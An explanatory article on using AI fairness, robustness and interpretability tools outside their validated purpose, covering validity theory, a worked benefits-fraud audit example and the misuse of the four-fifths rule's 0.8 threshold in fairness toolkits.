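# Using AI fairness, robustness and interpretability tools outside what they were built to measure

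## The tools, and what it means to use one outside its purpose

An AI evaluation tool is any metric, software package, benchmark or test procedure used to measure a property of an AI system. The property may be fairness between groups of people, robustness when conditions change, or interpretability, meaning how well a person can understand what led the system to its output. Researchers and companies built most of these tools to answer a narrow question under particular conditions. When other people use a tool to answer a different question, it still produces a number, but they need evidence that the number is meaningful for that question, and they may not have that evidence.

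### Three families of tool

A fairness metric starts from a table of decisions. In one example, a bank's model has decided 500 loan applications, and each row records the applicant's sex and the model's decision (the figures in this example and the next two are invented). The model approved 180 of 300 men (60%) and 90 of 200 women (45%). A common metric, the impact ratio, divides one group's rate of favourable outcomes by the highest rate of any group, which here gives 0.45 ÷ 0.60 = 0.75. The calculation uses only those two columns, so the ratio doesn't show why the rates differ or whether the rejected women would have repaid. Other fairness metrics need a further column, such as a record of who defaulted, and compare the model's error rates between groups, so two metrics can give conflicting results for the same model. Toolkits are software packages that bundle several such metrics. AI Fairness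 360, originally from IBM, and Aequitas, from the University of Chicago, both appear in government guidance.

A robustness test on images takes a trained classifier, a set of labelled photographs and a rule for altering them. For example, a classifier might correctly name the road sign in 940 of 1,000 photographs. A test program then searches for the change to each photograph most likely to cause a mistake, shifting the brightness of each pixel by no more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255. The altered photographs look much the same to a person. If the classifier now gets 610 signs right, the test reports 94% accuracy on clean images and 61% on altered ones. The limit of 8 steps is part of the result, because a looser limit would normally produce a lower score. The test doesn't measure how well the classifier handles fog or a sticker on the sign.

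The most familiar interpretability method is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it contributed to one model output. Suppose a lender's model estimates the average applicant's risk of default at 18% and one applicant's at 30%. The attribution method reruns the model many times with some of this applicant's details swapped for other people's, and records how the output changes. It might return +11 percentage points for existing debt, +7 for missed payments, −4 for income and −2 for years in the same job. These add up to 12, the gap between the applicant and the average. SHAP, one of the two most popular methods, has this adding-up property; LIME, the other, fits a simple model around the single case. The numbers describe how the model treated one person's data, but they don't establish that paying off the debt would secure the loan, let alone that debt causes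 default.

A safety benchmark for language models is a fixed set of prompts with a scoring method, used to rate how a model handles harmful requests or other hazards. The result is usually a percentage.

Developers run these tools while they build a system, to find faults and compare versions. Auditors run them on other people's systems. Regulators and public buyers write them into rules and contracts. In Chile, for example, guidance on government purchases of AI makes the purchasing agency, not the vendor, responsible for choosing suitable fairness metrics (Kaye and Dixon, 2023). Their review, *Risky Analysis*, written for the World Privacy Forum, an American non-profit research group, found governments and international bodies on every inhabited continent offering advice or software of this kind. The people who write such guidance are a fourth group of users, although they can recommend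 a metric without ever having run it.

### Construct, validity, reliability and validated purpose

A construct is the property one wants to know about. In the written part of a driving test, the construct is a learner's knowledge of the rules of the road, and the mark out of 50 is only a proxy for it. Reliability is consistency, so a learner who takes two versions of the test in the same week should get nearly the same mark. Validity is how far evidence supports a particular reading and use of the mark. If there is excellent evidence that people with high marks know the rules, but none that they can brake on ice, the mark is valid for deciding who may book a road test but not for deciding who may drive a school bus on icy roads.

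A tool's validated purpose is the question, population and conditions for which there is evidence that its result can be trusted. The written driving test, for example, might be validated for measuring knowledge of the country's traffic rules among learners who read the national language and take the test under supervision. If the examiners translate the test or let people take it at home, they need to check whether its results can still be trusted.

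Good reliability can hide poor validity. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), a critique of using language models as judges, links reliability to random error, which scatters repeated measurements, and validity to systematic error, which pushes them all the same way. If a driving theory test has no questions about motorways, averaging a learner's scores over ten attempts still won't measure what they know about motorways. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language-model evaluation, makes the same point about AI benchmarks, which can reproduce their scores while missing part of the construct they are meant to measure.

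Engineers use both words a little differently. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its risk management framework, *AI RMF 1.0*, in 2023 and is now revising it. In the framework, reliability means that a system keeps performing as required without failure. Validation means confirming, with objective evidence, that the "requirements for a specific intended use or application have been fulfilled". The second definition comes from an international quality standard and ties the evidence to a use, as the psychologists do.

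The psychologists' version is in the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* (2014), which the American Educational Research Association publishes with two other professional bodies and which a joint committee is revising. The *Standards* define validity as how well evidence and theory support an interpretation of scores for a proposed use. Some theorists object that this wrongly combines two questions: what a score means, and whether anyone should act on it. Shepard (2016) defends the joint definition, arguing that people design a test with a context of use in mind, so research on the test has to ask whether it is adequate for that purpose. For AI tools, Shepard's position is stronger. The bank's 0.75 is correct arithmetic, and problems arise only when someone draws a conclusion from it. Under this definition, no one can certify a tool as valid in general. A mathematics test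 may place pupils in the right class and still be a bad way to judge their teachers, and in educational testing whoever proposes the second use has to supply the evidence for it.

This is harder in AI because its constructs are so loosely defined. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) contrasts benchmarks with rulers and scales because a benchmark measures an abstract property only indirectly, while length has a settled metric. It cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language-model benchmarks. More than half used a contested definition of the concept they were meant to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half were published with no reported argument or data to show that they measured it. The validated purpose of many benchmarks is therefore unknown.

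### Where "off-label" comes from

The term "off-label" comes from medicine. Before a company can sell a drug in the United States, it must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug is safe and effective for its intended uses. The approved label lists the conditions the drug treats, how to give it, and its risks. Doctors may generally prescribe a drug in ways the label doesn't cover when they judge that a patient needs it. FDA's *Understanding Unapproved Use of Approved Drugs "Off Label"* describes three ways of doing so: treating a different disease, giving the drug in a different form, or giving a different dose. In each case, the FDA has not determined whether the drug is safe and effective for that use.

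NIST's framework of January 2023 mentions "off-label use" of AI systems themselves, such as adjusting a model trained in one domain for use in another. In December of that year, Kaye and Dixon applied the phrase to the tools that measure AI systems, using it to mean applying a method outside its original intended applications. They reported that seven of the 18 sets of official guidance and software they reviewed in detail included at least one measure they considered off-label or otherwise unsuitable.

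That definition needs a small change. Taken literally, it counts any method adapted from another field as off-label, including SHAP, which was designed to explain models but takes its mathematics from game theory. It also leaves out tools that people use exactly as their makers intended but that nobody has checked. Defining off-label use by evidence, as the use of a tool outside its validated purpose, avoids both problems.

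Off-label use in this sense is not automatically wrong. The Congressional Research Service's *Off-Label Use of Prescription Drugs* describes it as sometimes a reasonable choice in medicine, for example when a doctor gives a child a drug that researchers tested only in adults. It is also very common. Kateel, Hegde and Holla (2025), in *Mapping the therapeutic versatility of WHO essential medicines*, examined 486 drugs on the World Health Organization's essential list and found documented off-label uses for 60% of them. The highest grade of evidence supported only 11% of those uses.

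*Association of Off-label Drug Use and Adverse Drug Events* (Eguale et al., 2016) reports on a study that followed 46,021 adults at primary care clinics in Quebec, where doctors could note the reason for each prescription in the electronic records. After statistical adjustment, off-label use without strong scientific support carried a 54% higher risk of an adverse event than on-label use. For off-label use with strong support, the estimated risk was 10% higher, but the margin of error ran from 12% lower to 38% higher, so the researchers could not distinguish the risk from that of on-label use. The study was observational, and patients who receive unusual prescriptions may be sicker in ways the adjustment missed. Still, the pattern suggests that the extra risk comes more from missing evidence than from the departure from the label.

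A plausible rationale for an off-label use is no substitute for testing it. Hormone replacement therapy is approved for menopause symptoms, but doctors began prescribing it to prevent heart disease because observational data looked encouraging. A randomised trial then showed that it increased heart disease (Kadiyala, Chenoweth and Watanabe, 2025, *Off-label policy through the lens of trazodone usage and spending*).

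Someone who uses an AI evaluation tool outside its purpose can often gather the missing evidence. The bank in the first example could plant a known bias in a copy of its model and see whether the impact ratio falls. If it does, the bank has some grounds for using the ratio as a warning sign of bias, but not for using it to decide whether the model is fair. *EvalSafetyGap* accepts that a benchmark that responds to a meaningful change can be useful even if it is unfit to serve as a broad label.

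Most AI evaluation tools, unlike drugs, have no label whose wording a regulator approved after reviewing the evidence. Kaye and Dixon note that many come with minimal documentation. A user often has to piece together the validated purpose from the original research and later studies.

### Four kinds of mismatch

Off-label uses of AI evaluation tools go wrong in four main ways.

- The wrong quantity. The tool measures something other than the construct in question, as when an auditor offers an impact ratio as evidence that a model predicts repayment equally well for men and women. The ratio contains no information about repayment.
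- The wrong population or conditions. The tool measures a relevant quantity, but the evidence comes from different people, data or surroundings. A road-sign classifier that did well on sharp daylight photographs may do badly in snow, an example of distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a system was tested on and the data it meets in use.
- A threshold carried over from another setting. Someone chose the line between pass and fail for a reason, and the reason may not travel with the number. The four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb from 1978 US hiring guidelines, puts the line at an impact ratio of 0.8, and developers have since coded the same 0.8 into software for decisions that have nothing to do with American hiring.
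- A conclusion wider than the test. The measurement is sound and the sentence somebody writes about it is too big. A supplier who reports 61% accuracy under small changes in brightness has described a test, while one who goes on to call the classifier "robust" has also vouched for fog and for stickers.

One case can involve several of these at once. For example, a lender outside the United States might approve its model because the impact ratio is 0.82, and then advertise the model as fair. The lender would be applying a threshold outside the setting it was made for and drawing too broad a conclusion, and it might also be measuring the wrong quantity.

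A broken tool differs from one used outside its purpose because it fails even at the job its makers intended. A program that divides by the wrong group's approval rate is broken in any setting. A tool can also be broken because its results are unreliable. Kaye and Dixon point out that LIME samples at random, so a second run on the same decision can produce a different explanation. They also cite an audit by Rhea and colleagues of two personality-prediction systems for hiring, which were so unstable on key aspects of measurement that the auditors would not accept them as valid tests.

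Some people misrepresent a tool's results deliberately. A company might run nine fairness metrics and publish only the one it passed, or adjust an explanation until it no longer shows an embarrassing input. Kaye and Dixon cite research warning that whoever provides an explanation "might manipulate the explanation for her own ends". This can be hard for an outsider to tell from an honest mistake, since both may lead to the same sentence in an audit report. But they need different remedies, because an honest user can gather the missing evidence or narrow the claim, while a dishonest one already knows that the claim is too wide.

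## Checking whether a tool fits the question

Anyone who plans to rely on an evaluation tool, or on somebody else's report from one, can check the fit in seven steps:

1. Write down the claim, and the decision somebody will base on it.
2. Name the construct, and define it for this case.
3. State in one sentence what the tool computes.
4. List what must be true for that number to bear on the claim.
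5. Look for evidence that each condition holds in this setting.
6. Run a negative control, which is a case where the tool should report nothing.
7. Narrow the claim to fit the evidence, or change the tool.

The first four steps need no data, and they are often enough to expose a mismatch.

### Validity as an argument for a use

The check borrows from educational and psychological testing. Messick, in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* (1995), shared Shepard's joint view of validity and described two ways the meaning of a score can go wrong. In construct underrepresentation, the test misses part of what it is meant to measure. In construct-irrelevant variance, something else affects the score, as when a history exam written in difficult prose partly measures reading. Messick held that every assessment has some of both, so a trace of either doesn't disqualify a tool.

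Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into something closer to a procedure. The user writes out the argument that leads from the test responses to the decision, including every assumption, and then asks how plausible each part is. For the written driving test, the argument might be that a learner who got 46 out of 50 questions right would do about as well on other questions of the same sort, so they know the rules of the road, and so they are ready to book a road test. The first inference assumes that the 50 questions are a fair sample, and the last assumes that knowing the rules is what a learner needs at that stage. If the last inference fails, the learner may still know the rules. Kane says more generally that rejecting a use of a score doesn't necessarily discredit the interpretation behind it, and that supporting the interpretation doesn't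 justify the use.

When someone proposes a new use for a test, Standard 1.4 of the *Standards for Educational & Psychological Testing* makes it "incumbent on the user to justify the new interpretation" with a rationale and, if necessary, new evidence. The comment on the standard leaves the amount of evidence to professional judgement and allows experience with similar uses to be taken into account.

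The *Standards* don't bind people who audit AI systems, but *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) proposes a similar division of labour for AI law. Providers would supply evidence of what a system can do and where it fails. Organisations that deploy the system would have to justify relying on that evidence in their own setting, and an assessor would examine whether the evidence supports the claimed use. The paper calls the resulting account a Validity Case.

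### From a concept to a number

Steps 2 to 4 draw on measurement modelling, a method from the quantitative social sciences that *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) applied to computer systems. A measurement model is a set of assumptions about how the data we can collect relate to something we can't observe directly.

Their simplest example is height, where each measurement equals the true height plus an error. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many measurements approaches the true height. But on dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, and men do it more often and by more, so comparing the sexes using their profiles would exaggerate the difference in height. Errors that vary between groups are especially harmful in a fairness test, because the test compares groups.

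An abstract construct also requires a choice about what to measure. COMPAS, a risk-scoring system that American courts use, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years, but an arrest depends on what the police do as well as what the person does. Even income can be measured badly. Jacobs and Wallach cite a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British benefits system, which counted a claimant's income over a rolling one-month period. Someone who received £1,000 in wages on 30 March and another £1,000 on 29 April could lose benefits because they appeared to earn £2,000 a month.

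Jacobs and Wallach argue that many disputes over fairness metrics are really disputes about what fairness means, and therefore about values. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on evaluating generative AI, keep the two apart by dividing measurement into four levels:

- The background concept is the whole range of things people might mean by a word.
- The systematized concept is the explicit definition someone chooses for this measurement, including the observable signs that count.
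- The measurement instrument is the procedure that produces values, such as a classifier, a set of instructions for human annotators or a scoring rule.
- The measurement is the number that comes out.

Suppose a company wants to know how much of a chatbot's output demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every idea of what is demeaning. To systematize it, the company might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and list language patterns, such as comparing a group to an animal or a disease. The instrument could be trained annotators who count instances of those patterns, and the measurement is their total.

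Wallach and colleagues observe that machine-learning researchers often appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. When researchers skip the definition, people without technical training lose their best chance to object. A disabled reader could point out that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational", but would struggle to find the same gap in a classifier's code. The instrument also includes the scorer, not just the questions. When Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, recombined the parts of five safety benchmarks, changing the scorer tended to affect the results more than changing the prompts did.

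### A benefits-fraud model, step by step

In this invented example, a city pays housing support to 20,000 people, 4,000 of them migrants. Once a year, a model scores every claimant's file and flags those it rates most likely to be fraudulent. Investigators open a case on each flagged person, which can delay payments for weeks. The council wants to know whether the model treats migrants fairly, so a consultant runs a fairness toolkit on last year's records.

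The toolkit's report covers selection rates. The model flagged 8% of migrant claimants (320 people) and 4% of other claimants (640 people). Since the favourable outcome is not being flagged, the toolkit compares 92% with 96%, returns an impact ratio of 0.96 and marks it as a pass. The consultant tells the council that the model is fair.

The council starts by writing down the claim, "the model treats migrants fairly", and the decision, which is whether to renew the model unchanged for another year (step 1). Fairness could mean, for example, that investigators open cases on migrants and non-migrants at the same rate, or that the model catches the same share of the fraud in each group. After talking to a migrants' advice centre, the council chooses a third meaning, that an honest migrant should be no more likely to be flagged than an honest non-migrant (step 2). *A shared standard for valid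 measurement of generative AI systems' capabilities* gives a template for definitions, "the [amount] of a [concept] in a [population] of [instances]". In this form, the council needs the rate of wrongful flags among each group's honest claims last year.

The toolkit divides the share of migrants who were not flagged by the share of other claimants who were not flagged (step 3). Writing this out makes one problem clear. Flags are rare, so both shares are close to 100% and the ratio is close to 1, even though the model flagged migrants twice as often. Dividing the migrants' flag rate by the other claimants' flag rate would have given 2. Both calculations are correct, but the consultant reported only the first, which was more reassuring.

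For either ratio to bear on the claim, at least four things must be true (step 4):

- The records identify migrants correctly.
- A flag leads to an investigation, whichever group the claimant belongs to.
- Last year's claims resemble next year's.
- A comparison of all claimants gives the same answer as a comparison of honest claimants.

The council can check the first three conditions from its own files (step 5). The records list nationality, so migrants who have become citizens count as non-migrants, and the council corrects this from the population register. Suppose the correction barely changes the totals. The case log shows that investigators opened a case on every flagged person, and next year's eligibility rules are the same. But there is no evidence for the fourth condition, because the file that the consultant loaded into the toolkit has no column showing who committed fraud, so the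 number does not support the claim.

A negative control shows how much that matters (step 6). The easiest one is to shuffle the "migrant" labels at random among the 20,000 claimants and count the flags again. In about 95 shuffles out of 100, the claimants labelled as migrants would get between 168 and 216 flags. The real count of 320 is far outside that range, so the gap in flag rates isn't due to chance, and the toolkit doesn't report gaps when there are none.

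Shuffling can't test whether a gap in flags amounts to unfairness as the council has defined it. That test needs a control that isolates the construct. In the chatbot example, Wallach and colleagues suggest checking the scores of text that is hostile or negative but doesn't demean the chosen groups. Researchers run a comparable check on saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a model, by randomising the model's internal values. The council's analyst can simulate two cities and decide in advance who is honest in each. In both cities, the model catches 53% of fraudulent claimants in every group.

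| | Simulated city A | Simulated city B |
|---|---|---|
| Migrants who commit fraud | 10% | 2% |
| Others who commit fraud | 2% | 2% |
| Honest migrants flagged | 3% | 7.1% |
| Honest others flagged | 3% | 3% |
| All migrants flagged | 8% | 8% |
| All others flagged | 4% | 4% |
| Impact ratio | 0.96 | 0.96 |

City A is the negative control because honest people there face the same risk regardless of group. In city B, honest migrants face more than twice the risk. The toolkit's output is identical for both cities, so a council that trusts the pass will wrongly clear the model in city B. Treating the doubled flag rate as proof of unfairness would instead lead it to wrongly condemn the model in city A. Selection rates have both of the problems Messick describes. They leave out honesty, which is central to the construct, and they vary with how common fraud is, which is not part of it.

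The council already holds most of the data needed to fill the gap in the reasoning. Last year's case files show that 42 of the 320 flagged migrants had committed fraud and 278 had not. Among the 640 other flagged claimants, 170 had and 470 had not. To estimate how many honest claimants the model did not flag, reviewers check a random sample of 400 unflagged claimants from each group and find four cases of fraud in each, or 1%. The real city therefore looks like city B, since the model flagged 278 of about 3,920 honest migrants (7.1%) and 470 of about 15,680 other honest claimants (3%).

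The random sample is small, but the result barely depends on it. If 3% of unflagged migrants had committed fraud instead of 1%, the figure for honest migrants would rise only from 7.1% to 7.2%.

The case files are a bigger worry, because they use detected fraud as a proxy for fraud, as COMPAS uses arrests as a proxy for reoffending. An investigator who knows that a claimant is a migrant may search harder, or record a mistake on a form as a deliberate lie. The council can have other staff re-check a batch of closed cases against a common checklist, without seeing the claimant's nationality or the model's score. If they find that investigators recorded honest migrants as fraudulent, the true gap is wider than 7.1% against 3%.

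The council now has the two options in step 7. It can keep the consultant's figures and narrow the claim to "last year the model flagged 8% of migrants and 4% of other claimants", which is accurate and a good reason to look further. Or it can change the tool and compare wrongful flags. That comparison contradicts the consultant's conclusion, so the council cannot cite fairness as a reason to renew the model unchanged.

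### How much evidence is enough

A small agency may be unable to afford a separate validation study for every use of a metric. Requiring one could lead many agencies to stop testing, and an imperfect test may be better than none. In *Measurement to Meaning* (2025), Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues argue for more validation but call it intractable to create a tailored evaluation for every claim. Official guidance is nevertheless moving towards tailored tests. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026), NIST's draft AI 200-2 sets out a four-stage method for organisations to build their own assessments.

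Wallach and colleagues reply that people can use their framework without consulting social scientists, although they recommend doing so when the stakes are high. This makes it easier to define a concept, but it doesn't help much with collecting data.

Salaudeen and colleagues argue that the evidence required should grow with the gap between what the tool measures and what the user claims. Their example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. A developer might claim that a model accurately answers graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those subjects. To support this, the developer needs to show that the questions cover the subjects well and that the result holds for similar questions elsewhere. Dropping the words "multiple-choice" makes the claim broader, because the model would have to do as well without a list of answers to choose from.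 Claiming that the model has general reasoning abilities requires much more, including evidence that GPQA scores agree with other measures of reasoning and don't simply reflect something else, such as memorisation.

Benchmarks meant to measure the same thing can rank models differently. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) compared how 56 benchmarks ranked 53 models. The accuracy score on BBQ, which is supposed to measure social bias, produced rankings closer to those from reasoning benchmarks than to those from other bias benchmarks. Companies report only BBQ accuracy for many recent commercial releases, so their customers may be learning more about the models' reasoning than about their bias.

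People can sometimes support a narrow claim without defining the construct. In an example from Salaudeen and colleagues, if scores on Mathematical Olympiad problems reliably predict how well a system answers textbook questions in linear algebra, people can use them for that without agreeing on what mathematical reasoning is. Messick was stricter and wanted any such correlation to make theoretical sense. The prediction is probably enough for a low-stakes choice between two systems. Relying on it for longer is riskier, because a user who doesn't know why a correlation holds won't know when to expect it to fail.

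Narrowing a claim also has a drawback, because, as Kane notes, more ambitious claims tend to be more useful, though they are harder to support. "The model flagged 8% of migrants" is easy to defend, but it doesn't answer the council's question. Where a study is impossible, perhaps because the samples are too small, Messick allows the user to rely more on other evidence, as long as the evidence as a whole still makes a compelling argument.

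The stakes matter as well as the breadth of the claim. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* rejects any universal accuracy threshold and recommends that assessors consider how severe an error would be, who would suffer it and whether anyone could reverse it. It also says assessors can stop checking when the same action would be justified under every possibility the evidence leaves open. If the council only wanted to decide whether to read the case files, the doubled flag rate would be enough, because reading them makes sense in both city A and city B.

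Whether the council should renew the model depends on which city it is in. Even for that decision, it could skip the random sample of 800 people. Based on the existing case files, honest migrants fare worse unless more than half of the unflagged non-migrants were committing fraud. The council would do better to spend the money on re-checking closed cases, since the comparison depends on investigators having judged both groups by the same standard.

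## Fairness thresholds: the four-fifths rule outside American hiring

Several widely used fairness toolkits use the four-fifths rule's threshold, an impact ratio of 0.8, to separate fair models from unfair ones. In American hiring, federal agencies used the threshold only to decide which employers' results needed a closer look, and they attached exceptions that the toolkits' developers left out.

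### The rule in the 1978 Guidelines

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits American employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required workers to have finished high school or passed a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded black workers disproportionately, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Court held that Title VII prohibited the requirements, under what is now called the doctrine of disparate impact.

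The four-fifths rule is a paragraph in the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*, which four federal agencies jointly adopted in 1978 and which is part of the Code of Federal Regulations. One of the agencies was the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. Under the rule, if any race, sex or ethnic group is selected at less than four-fifths (80%) of the rate of the most successful group, the gap will "generally be regarded by the Federal enforcement agencies as evidence of adverse impact", which is another name for disparate impact. A rate above four-fifths generally will not be regarded as such evidence.

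Most of the paragraph deals with exceptions:

- A smaller gap may still be adverse impact if it is "significant in both statistical and practical terms", or if the employer's actions discouraged a group from applying.
- A larger gap may not be adverse impact if it rests on small numbers and isn't statistically significant, or if a special recruiting programme brought in an unusual pool of applicants.
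- When the numbers are too small to be reliable, the agencies may look at a longer period, or at results from the same procedure elsewhere.

The Guidelines cover only employment decisions, and they exclude discrimination by age or disability. They also start with the whole selection process, and if that shows no adverse impact, the agencies don't usually examine each stage. An employer who screens CVs with software and then holds interviews would therefore first compare everyone who applied with everyone hired. A toolkit that analyses only the screening model's output measures just one stage of that process.

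An employer whose procedure has an adverse impact must normally validate it, for example by showing that test scores predict job performance. The Guidelines refer employers to the 1974 edition of the psychologists' *Standards*, which preceded the edition that defines validity by use. The agencies therefore used the four-fifths ratio to decide which employers had to produce evidence of validity, and then judged the hiring test on that evidence.

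*Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the three stages of a disparate impact claim in court. The plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective practice with less disparate impact.

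According to *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022), the impact ratio matters only at the first stage, and even there courts give more weight to tests of statistical significance. Those tests can give conflicting results. In *Stevenson v. City & County of San Francisco* (2016), one expert used Fisher's exact test and found no significant disparity, while the other used a chi-square test and found one. The parties may also dispute the comparison group. If women say that they are underrepresented among firefighters in Brooklyn, for example, a court has to decide whether to compare the firefighters with the people of Brooklyn or of all New York.

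### From a guideline to a formula

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues turned the rule into mathematics in *Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015). Their data set records a yes-or-no decision C and a protected attribute X, which is 1 for the majority group and 0 for the minority. The data set has disparate impact if

Pr(C = YES | X = 0) ÷ Pr(C = YES | X = 1) ≤ 0.8

The top of the fraction is the minority's rate of favourable decisions and the bottom is the majority's. Watkins and colleagues work out which changes to the original sentence would produce this formula:

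1. The original describes what certain agencies will generally regard as evidence. In the formula, a low ratio *is* disparate impact. The agencies' discretion has gone, along with the later stages of the legal test.
2. "Selection rate" becomes the rate of positive outcomes, and employment decisions become any decision with a good and a bad outcome. Somebody now has to choose which outcome is good. That is usually easy for a job offer, but harder for bail set at a sum the defendant can't afford.
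3. "Any race, sex, or ethnic group" becomes an attribute with two values, so an analyst may have to merge several groups into one.
4. The group with the highest rate becomes the majority group. The two are often the same, but not always.
5. An analyst applies the formula to a data set, and whoever happens to be in it becomes the comparison population.

The third and fourth changes can turn a failing result into a passing one. A hypothetical factory hires 200 of 500 white applicants (40%), 60 of 100 Asian applicants (60%) and 30 of 100 black applicants (30%). Under the Guidelines, the other rates are compared with the Asian rate, which is the highest. This gives 0.50 for black applicants and 0.67 for white applicants, both well below 0.8. To use the formula, an analyst might code white applicants as 1 and everyone else as 0. The merged group has a rate of 90 in 200, or 45%, and the formula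 returns 45 ÷ 40 = 1.13. The factory passes because merging the groups combines the low black rate with the high Asian rate.

Watkins and colleagues suggest dividing each group's rate by the highest rate and reporting the lowest result, which for the factory is 0.50. With only two groups, requiring this result to be at least 0.8 is the same as requiring the ratio of their rates to lie between 0.8 and 1.25, whichever rate is the numerator. (Their paper misprints the upper limit as an expression that equals 5.) They consider this a partial repair because it does not restore the exceptions or the rest of the law, and they ask researchers to stop calling the metric "disparate impact".

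They also call the metric irrelevant to a legal finding, which is too strong for American hiring. Their analysis covers courts and deliberately leaves out regulators, but the agencies wrote the rule for their own use, and an employer with a ratio of 0.6 had good reason to expect questions from the agencies. The objection is much stronger for a bank's lending or a hospital's referrals, which the Guidelines never covered.

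### The threshold in fairness toolkits

In February 2022, Watkins and colleagues examined seven products that calculate the ratio. Six suggested a threshold of 80%.

| Product | Name for the ratio | Suggested threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Aequitas | Impact parity | 0.8 to 1.25, also for other metrics |
| AI Fairness 360 | Disparate impact ratio | 0.8 |
| Audit-AI | 4/5 test | 0.8 |
| Salesforce Einstein | Disparate impact | 0.8 |
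| FairPlay Mortgage Fairness Monitor | Adverse impact ratio | 0.8, with a further band up to 0.9 |
| H2O.ai | Adverse impact ratio | 0.8 |
| Fairlearn | Selection rate ratio | None |

Some of the documentation was wrong about the law. Audit-AI's documentation called 0.80 "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC" and applied it to every field, with no warning that other rules might govern lending or housing. An H2O.ai blog post recommended the analysis especially for intentional discrimination, although a disparate impact claim doesn't depend on intent. A tutorial for AI Fairness 360 applies the hiring threshold to health care. It uses data on medical spending and counts a classifier as fair if 1 − min(DI, 1/DI) < 0.2, where DI is the disparate impact metric. This is equivalent to a DI between 0.8 and 1.25.

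Aequitas extended the threshold furthest. According to its example report, "any disparity measure between 0.8 and 1.25 will be deemed fair", and that includes ratios of error rates. Suppose a fraud model wrongly flags 49% of honest people in one group and 40% in another. The ratio is 1.23, so the model passes, although it wrongly flags 90 more people per thousand honest people in the first group than in the second. A second model that wrongly flags 0.7% and 0.5% has a ratio of 1.4, so it fails, although the gap is only two people per thousand. The Guidelines set the four-fifths threshold for selection rates and give no reason to apply it to error rates.

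*Aequitas* (Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues, 2018) lets users set the threshold themselves and presents the 80% rule as one example. But a user who copies the example report gets a threshold of 0.8 without having chosen it.

Watkins and colleagues praise Fairlearn, which started at Microsoft, for giving the ratio a plain name that describes the calculation and for suggesting no threshold. They also praise its documentation for warning about "portability traps", the mistake of assuming that a tool made for one social setting will work in another. In their warning about scale, they count at least 600,000 downloads of these toolkits, but more than 390,000 of those were downloads of Fairlearn. The toolkits that did suggest 0.8 had about 280,000 downloads, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the threshold.

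### Three calculations

If a lender approves 90% of men and 75% of women, the impact ratio is 75 ÷ 90 = 0.83, which passes the four-fifths rule. But the lender refuses 10% of men and 25% of women, and comparing those rates gives 10 ÷ 25 = 0.40, well below the 0.8 threshold. The Guidelines compare selection rates, so a strict reading would use 0.83, and the lender can report a pass while refusing women two and a half times as often as men.

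A ratio of 0.8 allows a gap of up to a fifth of the highest rate. If an employer hires 5% of men, the allowed gap is one percentage point. If a lender approves 90% of men, the allowed gap is 18 points, so the lender could refuse 10% of men and 28% of women and still reach 0.8. For the same reason, the benefits-fraud model in the example reached 0.96 even though it flagged migrants twice as often as other claimants.

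If a small firm hires 3 of 10 women and 5 of 10 men, the ratio of the hiring rates is 0.60, far below the 0.8 threshold. But if the firm had picked its eight hires at random from the 20 applicants, a gap at least this large would arise about 65% of the time (Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.65). The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from about 0.2 to 1.9, so the data are compatible with severe discrimination against women, with none, and with discrimination against men. The Guidelines' exception for small numbers is meant for cases like this, but the firm fails if its ratio is simply compared with 0.8.

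If the firm had hired one more woman, the ratio would be exactly 0.80. That would still count as disparate impact under Feldman's formula, which includes ratios equal to the threshold. Aequitas would classify the result as fair, because its fair range also includes 0.80. The Guidelines mention only rates below and above four-fifths, so they don't address this case.

A large employer can have the opposite problem, passing the rule despite a statistically significant gap. For example, it might select 4,500 of 10,000 women (45%) and 5,000 of 10,000 men (50%). The ratio is 0.90, above the 0.80 threshold, but the gap is about seven times its standard error (z ≈ 7), and statisticians usually treat two as significant. The confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.87 to 0.93. At the men's rate, the employer would have selected 500 more women. This could still be adverse impact under the Guidelines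 if the agencies also judged the gap significant in practical terms.

A significance test shouldn't simply replace the threshold, though. With 100,000 people in each group, rates of 49.5% and 50% also differ significantly, and few people would object to a ratio of 0.99. A useful report gives each group's rate and size, the gap between the rates and the uncertainty in that gap, so that readers can see whether the gap is large, whether chance could explain it, and how many people it affects.

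### What suits lending, medicine and risk scoring

In 2022, Watkins and colleagues wrote that lending regulators might ask for evidence that a lender had chosen the least discriminatory of all the models that were good enough for its business. Passing a fixed threshold doesn't show this, because it doesn't compare the model with the alternatives. Suppose the lender in the first calculation trains more versions of its model and finds one that approves 90% of men and 84% of women, with no increase in losses. The new version has a ratio of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the original. Both pass the four-fifths rule, so a lender that stopped at the first passing model would miss the less discriminatory one.

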